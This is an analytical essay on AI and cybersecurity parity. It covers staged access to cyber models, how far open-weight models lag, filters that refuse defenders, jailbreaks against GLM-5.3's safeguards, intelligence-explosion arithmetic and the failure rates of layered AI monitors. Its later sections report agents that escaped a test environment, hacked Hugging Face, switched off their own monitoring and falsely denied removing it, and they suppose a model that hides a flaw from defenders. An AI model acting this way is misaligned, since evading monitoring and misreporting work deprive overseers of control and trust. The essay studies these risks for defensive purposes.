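Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it to about 50 organisations under Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers had a similar model. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* names Apple, Amazon, Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Microsoft and Nvidia among them. The price was $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) the model read and $125 per million it wrote. Anthropic committed $100 million in credits to cover the participants' use, enough for about 80 searches as large as OpenAI's $1.2 million run on Linux.

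By 22 May the partners and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the web's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Several partners reported finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

Repairs went much more slowly, at least in open-source software. Anthropic had reported 530 serious bugs to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. It had yet to report another 827 confirmed bugs, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down. The number of patches was low partly because the programme was only six weeks old and the usual deadline for a repair is 90 days, but a head start helps defenders little if it ends before the bugs are fixed.

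Power, water and telephone companies and healthcare providers were poorly represented at first. On 2 June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them from those industries. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). This rule is sensible because an intruder in a partner's network might get to use the model, but it also tends to exclude the organisations with the weakest defences.

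A small water utility might not need access to Mythos if its suppliers had it. A hospital that runs Windows benefits from Microsoft's place in the programme if it installs the updates. But access cannot help with old equipment whose supplier no longer writes patches.

Anthropic hopes for "a permanent advantage for defenders", but defenders can suddenly lose access to its models. In 2026, the US government issued an export-control directive to suspend all access to two later Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A defender who relies on one company's model therefore needs a second option.

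### Vetted individuals and security suppliers

OpenAI admitted far more people to its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. By the spring it was expanding to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. The participants include US Bank and the security company Zscaler. OpenAI offered $10 million in credits and prohibited members from stealing data, making malicious software or testing systems without permission.

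In June OpenAI began letting vetted security companies build its models into the products they sell (Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026)). This is probably the most promising way for these models to protect a school or small hospital, which may have nobody who could run one but may already pay a company to watch its network. In August OpenAI expanded the scheme to close what it called a "growing defense gap" (OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026)).

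OpenAI's security models have had good results, for example with Firefox and radare2. But the more people a company vets and approves for access, the more likely it is that one of them is lying or has lost a password to a criminal.

### How long the head start lasts

Restricting access to a model gives defenders time only until someone publishes the weights of a similar one. The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and held back its weights for two weeks while selected security partners used it (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). Z.ai released them less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

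Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived. The research group Epoch AI rated GLM-5.3 slightly below Mythos Preview, at 160 versus 165 on its index of cybersecurity ability. That put GLM-5.3 between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) bases the estimate in its title on these scores. The best closed models had by then reached 171. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

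The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a slightly shorter lag in July. It tested Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, on 70 short security tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. On the short tasks, the model did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On the simulated attacks, it did about as well as closed models released nearly seven months earlier. In 2025 the lag had mostly been six to ten months, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 similar in security skills to a closed model four months older. The tests differ too much to show whether the lag is still shrinking.

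The lag looks shorter in general ability. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports an average gap of four months over the first months of the year. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. However, public tests may overstate the ability of open models. An analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones.

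A six-month lead helps defenders but can still leave many machines unpatched. Suppose a defender finds a flaw on the day she gets a new model, the developer releases a patch 90 days later, and owners then patch half of the remaining machines every 43 days, the median Verizon measured. When an open-weight model catches up after 180 days, 23% of the machines are still unpatched. With Moody's median of 87 days, the share is 49%. A two-week delay like Z.ai's helps much less. Even if every patch were ready on the first day, owners would fix only about a fifth of the machines in that time at Verizon's rate.

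Attackers may not have to wait for the open models to catch up, either. In an isolated test described by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six recent versions of the browser for about $1,000 each, but it failed to do the same with Chrome. So once someone publishes a fix, a weaker model may be able to exploit a flaw that only the strongest model could find.

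### Refusals that stop defenders

Developers train models sold to the public to refuse dangerous requests, and often add filters that block them. In security work, attackers and defenders can make identical requests. A defender checking whether a flaw is serious may ask for a working exploit, and one cleaning up after a break-in may ask what a piece of malicious code does. The model usually lacks the context to tell who owns the computer in question, as in Narayanan and Kapoor's example of phishing emails.

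Attackers are also rare among the people who ask, so even a fairly accurate filter can block far more defenders than attackers. If one security request in 1,000 comes from an attacker, a filter that blocks 99% of malicious requests and 2% of honest ones would block 99 requests from attackers and 1,998 from defenders out of every 100,000. To block only one honest request for each malicious one, it would have to cut its error rate on honest requests from 2% to about 0.1%.

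Vetted access is meant to solve this problem by establishing who is asking. OpenAI made GPT-5.4-Cyber more likely than the standard model to help with legitimate security work. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets professionals look for flaws and test defences without some of the usual safeguards. Both arrangements suit security teams that apply in advance, but they are less useful to a town council that has never heard of either programme when it discovers an intruder in its network.

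Meanwhile, an attacker can choose a model that hardly refuses. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro, another open-weight model, declined some of AISI's tasks, the testers simply asked again. Strict refusals on closed models could therefore leave a law-abiding defender with less help than a criminal gets. Those refusals still have some value, because the best closed models are months ahead of open-weight ones and refusals make them harder for criminals to use.

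### Should developers publish the weights?

Baptista and Chen reported in August that Z.ai had argued for giving advanced defensive tools to open-source developers and small security teams, rather than leaving control to a few companies with closed models. LeCun, Buterin, and Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about concentrated power. AISI lists more ordinary benefits of open-weight models. An organisation can run one on its own machines without sending data to anyone, adapt it to its work, and rely on it not to change or disappear.

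Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Clem Delangue, who runs the company, argues that once defenders have built something that works against one attacker, they can reuse it against a huge number of others. Papadatos, of SaferAI, thinks this is overstated. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

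The objection to publishing a model's weights is that nobody can undo it. AISI points out that once the weights are public, people can remove the refusals and share copies. Z.ai had added filters, monitoring and refusal training to GLM-5.3, but Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so an independent test would be more convincing, but AISI easily got past the safeguards on earlier open models, which supports the result.

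It is harder to say whether this does much harm in practice. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in the autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos had leaked in April. GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month, and he saw little evidence that much had changed. He called the warnings a falsifiable prediction that was on course to fail. A rush of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which people named "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he mostly stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He still thought open models were providing balance, and noted that an exploit is only one step in an attack.

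Lambert was right to look for actual damage, but two months is a short trial, and a rise in disclosures can also mean that defenders are finding more. Published models are especially worrying for a lasting loss of control because no developer can switch off every copy. But as long as open models trail the frontier, defenders with access to frontier models will have stronger AI than anyone who sets an open model loose. That advantage offers little protection if some level of ability is enough to do irreversible harm regardless of what the defenders have.

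### A model that needs no release

Staged release is based on the assumption that the attacker is a person waiting for access. A criminal cannot use a model that only Anthropic and 50 partners have, so the partners get a head start. A misaligned model does not have to wait, because it is running inside its developer's own systems before the first partner receives it. At that point, outside software still has every flaw that only this model could find.

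Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) summarises how, in July 2026, an AI found new vulnerabilities, escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face's network. OpenAI was running the test itself, so Hugging Face could not have had warning from any model release timetable. Hugging Face defended itself with a model that AISI estimated was four to seven months behind the frontier.

The lag estimates also miss part of this gap. They count from the day a closed model became available, but Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company uses a model internally for three months before release, an open-weight model that is six months behind by the usual measure is nine months behind the company's internal models.

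Rules about release have the same weakness. Amodei's June essay proposed mandatory outside testing for four dangers, including loss of control, and letting the government block a model's deployment. Blocking release would protect the public from misuse by the model's users, but the model would still be running inside the company. He later proposed giving evaluators the same access as employees and having them examine the training process too, which comes closer to addressing the problem.

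A developer could give outside defenders a head start by letting them use a new model before its own staff give the model broad access to tools and networks. The developer could also first use the model, under tight restrictions, to search its own sandbox for weaknesses. That would do more to protect the developer's network from a thief or an older model than from the new model itself, which might not report everything it found.

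### Equal models in unequal numbers

Two sides can have the same model and still be far from parity if one can run it much more, because separate runs find partly different flaws. Suppose that a program has 100 flaws and each run has a 2% chance of finding any given one. If the runs are independent and the defender repairs whatever she finds, the results are roughly:

| Attacker's runs | Defender's runs | Unrepaired flaws the attacker can expect to hold |
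| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 | 15 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 100 | 10 | 71 |
| 10 | 100 | 2 |

An attacker can also concentrate on one program, while a defender has to divide her budget among all the programs she uses. Sharing the work offsets some of this disadvantage, since a software maker can search for flaws once on behalf of millions of customers.

Price matters for the same reason. At advertised rates, one of AISI's simulated network attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so $10,000 would buy an attacker about 118, 217 and 8,400 attempts respectively. But thousands of attempts help only if the model sometimes succeeds, and DeepSeek's model got less far into the network than the other two. Good tools can also make up for a weaker model. The security company Aisle said in June that its system was outperforming Mythos in several tests,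 according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, and that the amount of new capacity doubles every nine months. The security researcher Chris Rohlf argued in *AI + Cyber and the Security Dilemma* (2024) that AI should help defenders more than attackers. He also thought that a state which dominated chips, computing power and expertise might gain a nearly permanent lead, and that rivals might then race to catch up or steal the technology.

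This distribution favours defenders against criminals, because software makers and cloud companies can afford far more runs than a gang can. It would probably also favour them against a rogue model that had escaped to hijacked machines. A model still inside its developer's data centre is in a much stronger position, because it may be able to use some of the largest collections of chips in the world. The developer can cut off its access to those chips, but only if it notices what the model is doing.

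## How self-improvement could widen a lead

A developer can use its chips to run AI systems that do AI research, as well as to search for flaws. Parity depends on capability, but people usually measure a lead in months, and a three-month lead stays small only if the pace of progress stays about the same. If the leader's AI takes over most of its research, a three-month lead could amount to years of progress at today's pace. Defenders with the second-best model would then face a much stronger system than they had prepared for.

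### What a three-month lead is worth

Suppose AI speeds up a developer's research tenfold while its closest rival is three months behind. Over the next three months, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 30 months at the old pace. The rival then reaches the same point and gets the same speedup, so the gap stays at 30 months of old-pace progress, although the rival is still only three months behind by the calendar.

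If progress speeds up more gradually, the gap still widens, but later. If the rival follows the same path three months behind, the gap is always the progress the leader made in the last three months, which grows as the leader speeds up.

A tenfold speed-up is a fairly extreme assumption. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) guessed that if AI took over AI research completely, better software alone would have about a 60% chance of producing more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of producing more than ten. If progress is three times as fast, a three-month lead equals nine months of progress at the old speed.

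The example also assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader, which is unrealistic. Employees change jobs, researchers publish their ideas, and thieves may copy a model's weights. If rivals learn each idea a month after the leader has it and can use it immediately, the gap can't exceed one month of accelerated work, or ten months at the old pace. Suppliers of chips and training data also serve several developers, which helps keep those developers close together. A rival can also use the leader's model for its own research if the leader sells access.

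AI companies have caught up with one another before. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's rate of improvement rose by a similar factor in late 2025, and Anthropic then took the lead. Nostalgebraist suspects that the second speed-up came from Anthropic adopting the same method later. If so, OpenAI's head start of about a year did not become a lasting advantage.

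But Anthropic had a year to respond. If research moved ten times as fast, a year's progress would take about five weeks, while people would not change jobs or build data centres ten times as fast. Leaks and copying may therefore do less to help rivals keep up when the lead matters most.

Amodei wrote in 2025 that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" (quoted in Whitfill and Wu, 2025, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*). A growing lead would help defenders if the leader and its AI were both on their side, but it would be alarming if the leading AI were misaligned.

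### When each improvement pays for the next

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work. Progress accelerates only if better AI adds research effort faster than the problems get harder.

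Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson analysed this condition in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They define a software intelligence explosion as dramatic progress from better algorithms, data and training methods on existing chips. Their condition depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Software efficiency is how much AI work a developer gets from a given amount of computing power.

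Once AI does all the research, a developer that doubles its software efficiency can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Each doubling of efficiency requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but twice as many researchers are doing it. So each doubling takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the previous one. If r is above 1, the doublings come faster and faster. If it is below 1, they slow down. At exactly 1, growth is exponential.

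The value of r also determines what happens to a lead. Suppose the first doubling takes three months, and a rival starts down the same path three months after the leader:

| r | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Leader's advantage after 9 months | After 24 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 0.6 doublings | 0.3 doublings |
| 1 | Same length | 1 doubling | 1 doubling |
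| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 1.3 doublings | 5.4 doublings |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 3.5 doublings | No meaningful answer |

With an r of 1.2, the leader's software after two years is about 40 times as efficient as the rival's. With an r of 2, the formula gives infinite progress after about ten months. This result is unrealistic because software has limits, and r would fall as developers approached them.

Researchers can estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson did this for several areas of machine learning and computer science, measuring effort by the number of human researchers. They concluded that software was probably improving faster than effort was growing, so r was probably above 1. Davidson and Houlden later used a range for r of 0.4 to 3.6, centred on 1.2.

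More recent estimates are even closer to the threshold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts the figure for efficiency at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both triple each year, which gives a value of 1. It also lists other estimates of efficiency growth, from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, which imply values of r from about 0.4 to 2.1 if inputs triple. We therefore can't tell from the data whether a lead would shrink or explode.

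Tadepalli adds a second condition. AI must get more efficient at the research tasks it can already do, but the share of tasks it can't do must also shrink quickly enough, or the remaining human work will hold up the rest. He estimated that capability was improving more than fast enough, with a return of 3.45, though the 95% interval ran from 0.60 to 8.22. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations. The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, so this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion.

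Cunningham and colleagues calculated that AI progress would keep accelerating by itself only if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score of AI ability, raised research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's models gained 16 points after February 2025, and its engineers later reported that AI made them about four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). At 15% per point, they would have become more than nine times as productive. Even their estimate of four was probably too high, so the feedback appears to have fallen short over that period, although it has been getting stronger.

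Cunningham and colleagues, like LeCun, think AI is more likely to speed up its own progress in coding and mathematics than in every field at once. Faster progress there might do little for the wider economy at first. But because hacking is largely coding, it could still upset the parity between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity, where defenders rely on that parity most.

### Experiments need computing power

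Better software does not supply more chips, and researchers often have to train a model to find out whether an idea works, so a million AI researchers sharing one data centre might spend most of their time waiting for experiments. Eth and Davidson named this as one of the two main obstacles to an explosion, along with the months it can take to train each new generation of AI. But they argued that better algorithms have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient, so researchers might be able to keep speeding them up.

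How much self-improvement widens a lead depends partly on how easily thinking can replace experiments. An excellent researcher might need fewer experiments, by choosing them carefully or testing ideas on small models. But if every advance needs its own large experiment, extra researchers soon add almost nothing.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between staff and computing power from how the companies changed their mix of the two as wages and computing prices changed. A value above 1 means that more of one input can largely make up for less of the other, while a value of zero means research needs them in fixed proportions.

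Their first model gave 2.58, which would mean AI researchers could work around a shortage of chips. Their second model, which used the number of experiments close in size to the best current models as its input, gave −0.10. That is statistically indistinguishable from zero and would mean the shortage constrained them. The results differ because computing power got cheaper compared with wages, but frontier models grew so fast that an experiment on their scale became more expensive.

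If the second model is right, a software explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion. But they had only 27 observations, and they assumed that computing power for research was always a third of that for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024. A wrong ratio would affect the results little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but there is no good evidence that it did.

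The second model also casts doubt on Eth and Davidson's workaround. A better algorithm reduces the compute needed for an experiment of a given size, but it also lets the developer train a stronger frontier model on the same chips. If experiments have to grow in step with frontier models, the developer can't run any more of them than before. The workaround succeeds only if the developer can learn enough about large models from small experiments.

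A computing bottleneck would slow both the leader and its rivals, but it might slow rivals with fewer chips more, so it wouldn't necessarily preserve parity. Defenders would still have more time to install patches before the next model arrived.

### What OpenAI and METR measured

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates how often the company's AI agents complete the research tasks delegated to them without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models.

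This is rapid improvement, but the 46% figure covers only tasks of a certain length that researchers chose to delegate, so it doesn't measure how much of OpenAI's research AI does. Researchers may choose tasks they expect an agent to manage, and the mix of tasks can change from month to month.

Even if AI did 46% of the research instantly, the other 54% would still take as long as before, so research would go only about 1.9 times as fast (1 / 0.54). For a tenfold speed-up, AI would have to do 90% of the work instantly. This calculation assumes the kind of research stays the same, but AI could also help by doing experiments that nobody would otherwise have attempted.

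An earlier OpenAI report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), shows that the amount of work AI agents do can be a poor measure of research progress. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Yet over the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI expected its overall progress to be slower than such figures might suggest, partly because computing power would still limit it. It was still aiming to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

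The other striking measurement concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a version of this measure for OpenAI's models, tested on the company's own code. He acknowledged that publishing it would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand".

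METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, then analysed the 13 released models in the data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reported that the measure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

This does not mean that AI is becoming capable seven times as fast, because pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards for solving problems or behaving as its developers want. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that loss also barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came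 almost three years later. Loss alone therefore misses most of the progress in those years.

General capability indices don't show the same sudden break in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers have suggested an explanation, still a hypothesis, that models differ in how well they use additional output. Part of the break could also be a measurement artefact, since OpenAI tested its models on a small amount of text.

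Even a real acceleration in pretraining could have an ordinary cause. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved several problems at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 as the result of two years of research. If that explains the acceleration, human researchers did most of the work and the faster pace may not last. This explanation seems at least as plausible as AI speeding up AI research, though both could easily have happened together.

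A measure of speed can't distinguish between these explanations. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with a model in which AI can progress rapidly without amplifying its own improvements, and can begin amplifying them before anyone sees progress accelerate. Neither OpenAI's task figures nor METR's analysis gives a value for r or shows how far OpenAI is ahead of other companies. Loss scores are hard to compare between developers, which train their models on different data and divide text into tokens differently.

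Pachocki wants to slow the race by setting agreed limits based on loss. Each developer would stop at a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to continue. If the leader really had to wait, its rivals could catch up, which might help to preserve parity. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) warned on behalf of Anthropic that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. A company could put more effort into reinforcement learning instead, or spend the wait finding better training methods.

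When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models in August, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on those models fell by 59% in a week, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. A pause on one kind of training may therefore do little to slow the leader's research overall.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated whether a single AI project could suddenly leave the rest of the world behind, mostly on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky's institute collected the exchange in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is slang for a very fast takeoff.

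In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), Hanson suggested that machine intelligence might make the world economy double every week to month, instead of about every 15 years. But he expected the gains to be widely shared. He thought innovation comes mostly from small improvements, made by many people who buy, copy and build on one another's work. In his view, a competent AI would need more accumulated knowledge than any small team could produce alone. Farming and industry had also greatly sped up growth without leaving the first farmers or factory owners in control of everything.

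Yudkowsky thought that AI differed from these precedents. A company that invents a better machine still has the same human brains, but an AI that improves its own thinking can use that improvement to find the next one. He pointed out that human brains are only a few times larger than those of chimpanzees and have much the same basic design, yet humans are enormously more powerful. A few insights might take one AI across a similar threshold. Other projects might be unable to copy its improvements because their systems worked differently, so the leader could go from modest ability to overwhelming superiority before anyone else responded.

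So far, AI development looks more like Hanson's picture in several respects. Frontier models learn from text that millions of people wrote, need enormous data centres, and come from several companies that are often only months apart. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better model design. This fits Hanson's emphasis on accumulated knowledge, though the results may not hold for the largest models or for companies' private methods.

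Yudkowsky was right that AI would improve mainly through general methods that produce progress in many subjects at once, rather than through programmers adding one piece of knowledge after another. AI now helps developers find better methods. His scenario begins when AI can do most of the research needed to improve itself. OpenAI's figures suggest that it can't yet, so the close competition of recent years is only weak evidence against what he expected to happen after that point.

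The speed of progress is separate from how widely it is shared. If everyone exchanged every improvement immediately, they could all stay level even with an r of 2. A company with many more chips than its rivals could still keep a lead for years with an r below 1. Evidence for an intelligence explosion therefore supports Yudkowsky's local takeover only if the improvements also stay with whoever made them.

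### How much can numbers make up for?

Defenders will often have weaker models than the leader but many more copies of them. They may also have more chips, more people and physical control of most of the world's infrastructure. An attacker therefore needs a lead that is large enough to overcome these advantages and lasts long enough to be used.

Cunningham and colleagues discuss a formula for AI research that gives a rough way to think about the trade-off. Running more copies increases the amount of useful AI labour in proportion, and each extra point on Epoch's index multiplies it by e^γ. They cite estimates that imply a γ of 0.15 to 0.3, so one point is worth about 16% to 35% more copies. If the formula also applied to a contest between attackers and defenders, the defenders would need this many times as many copies to match a stronger AI:

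| Attacker's lead in points | With γ = 0.15 | With γ = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 20 |
| 30 | 90 | 8,100 |

Anthropic's recent models gained roughly one point a month, so the rows correspond to about 3, 10 and 30 months of progress at that pace. A three-month lead looks manageable, but a 30-month lead, as in the example of a tenfold speed-up, probably doesn't, because few defenders could run even 90 times as many copies as a leading AI company.

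If a hostile AI controlled a fifth of the world's AI chips and defenders used all the rest, the defenders would outnumber it four to one. On these assumptions, a lead of about five to nine points would cancel that advantage, and an AI improving at ten times the recent pace would gain that many points in two to four weeks. In practice, most of the other chips would be doing other work, so the defenders' advantage in numbers would be smaller.

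These figures could be badly wrong. The estimates of γ combine two older studies that used different tasks and generations of models, and neither study measured a fight. The formula also leaves out the advantage of already holding the territory. Defenders who have already patched their systems, or who can switch off a data centre, may not need to match the attacker's intelligence. Davidson's point that building the infrastructure for a takeover would take years also applies here.

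Some tasks may be beyond any number of weaker models. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Standard economic models imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli considers implausible. Likewise, even 8,000 copies of a defender's model won't find a flaw that is beyond that model's ability.

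Testers could narrow the uncertainty by giving many copies of an older model time to search a realistic network for flaws and repair them, then having a few copies of a newer model attack it. They could vary the number of copies and the gap between the models. The cyber evaluations discussed earlier don't do this. Hugging Face's defence with a model several months behind OpenAI's is encouraging, but it is a single case and doesn't show what would have happened with a gap of 30 months.

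## Whether defenders can trust the AI they use

The fifth assumption behind the defenders' argument is that their copies of the AI work for them. More copies help only if this is true. Against human attackers, it depends mostly on how well the AI performs. A criminal gang may run the same model as the bank it is trying to rob, but the bank's copy still works for the bank. That copy's mistakes help the gang only by chance, or because the gang has tampered with it.

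If the attacker is a misaligned AI, the defenders' tool may be a copy of it or a closely related model. The two may have had similar training and so share the same faults or even the same aims. The defenders may also have given their tool access to passwords, permission to change code and the job of watching for intruders.

### The insider problem

Insiders, who already have legitimate access to a system, are hard to stop because most defences are designed to keep outsiders out. A misaligned model that a company trusts to write its code, install its updates and read its security logs would be an insider. It would not need to break in, so patching vulnerabilities would not keep it out.

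When both sides run the same model, a defender who searches first may be able to remove every flaw the attacker would find, but only if her copy reports them all. Suppose it finds all 100 flaws in a program and reports 99. A human attacker who would find half of the flaws has a 50% chance of finding the remaining one. Another copy of the model may be able to identify the missing flaw, and then its chance is close to 100%. In both cases, the defender sees a list of 99 real flaws with no sign that one is missing.

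OpenAI's agents have already behaved like bad insiders during tests. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI Agents* (2026) reports that some broke into the company's systems and tampered with them, worked with other agents, and sometimes tried to hide what they had done. Others cheated on tasks that had nothing to do with security.

Two cases from October 2026 are more relevant to defenders, because the agents were doing ordinary coding work. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that on 3 October an agent working on a repair switched off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. It had earlier been told not to send messages while searching the company's chat history, and took this as a reason to suppress the alerts. In the other case, which OpenAI discovered on 6 October, an agent moving a program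 removed the monitoring so that the code would match an example, then told the user that it had not done so. Both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards and took routine instructions as permission to weaken them.

The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the models involved were GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, but it had no satisfying explanation and had not ruled out that the agents tend to evade monitoring.

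Clearer instructions should help if the agents were following instructions too literally, but if they tend to evade monitoring, they may get better at it as models improve. The false denial fits evasion slightly better, though it could also have been an ordinary error in describing the work. We can't calculate a failure rate from these few cases, because we don't know how many jobs the agents did and we only know about the failures somebody caught. Like OpenAI, Anthropic has had such problems, and its *Alignment* page lists a report from 9 October on unintended actions by Claude during tests and internal use.

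### Three checks and one shared fault

If defenders can't fully trust one model, they can use several checks. One model might review a patch, a second might watch the network, and a third might examine what the first two did. If each check fails 10% of the time, independently of the others, all three fail only 0.1% of the time, but a common-cause failure can undo most of that protection. With a 5% chance of a fault that defeats all three, such as a mistaken idea they all picked up in training, the chance that they all fail is

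0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 5.1%.

The shared fault accounts for nearly all of this, so more checks of the same kind hardly help:

| Number of checks | All fail, with no shared fault | With a 1% chance of a shared fault | With a 5% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.0% | 5.0% |

A check with different weaknesses helps much more than another check with the same ones. If the defender adds a human reviewer who misses half of all problems but doesn't have the shared fault, the chance that every check fails drops from 5.1% to about 2.5%. A fourth AI check that misses only 10% of problems but has the shared fault would leave it at just over 5%.

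The chance that at least one of 20 attacks gets past all three checks depends on what the 5% refers to. It is about 65% if every attack carries a fresh 5% risk, but only about 7% if the 5% is the chance that the models have a permanent hidden flaw. In the second case, though, a defender whose models do have the flaw loses every time.

The calculation also assumes that failures are random. A disloyal model could do every routine job perfectly and deliberately fail at a critical moment, so its record would be a poor guide to the probability of failure to use in the formula.

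### Drexler's narrow systems

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, made a detailed case that AI systems can check one another. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), he argued that very advanced AI need not be a single agent with broad goals of its own. Developers could build it as a collection of services, each for a limited task such as translation or engineering design. One service would develop new services, so the collection as a whole could do anything a general agent could.

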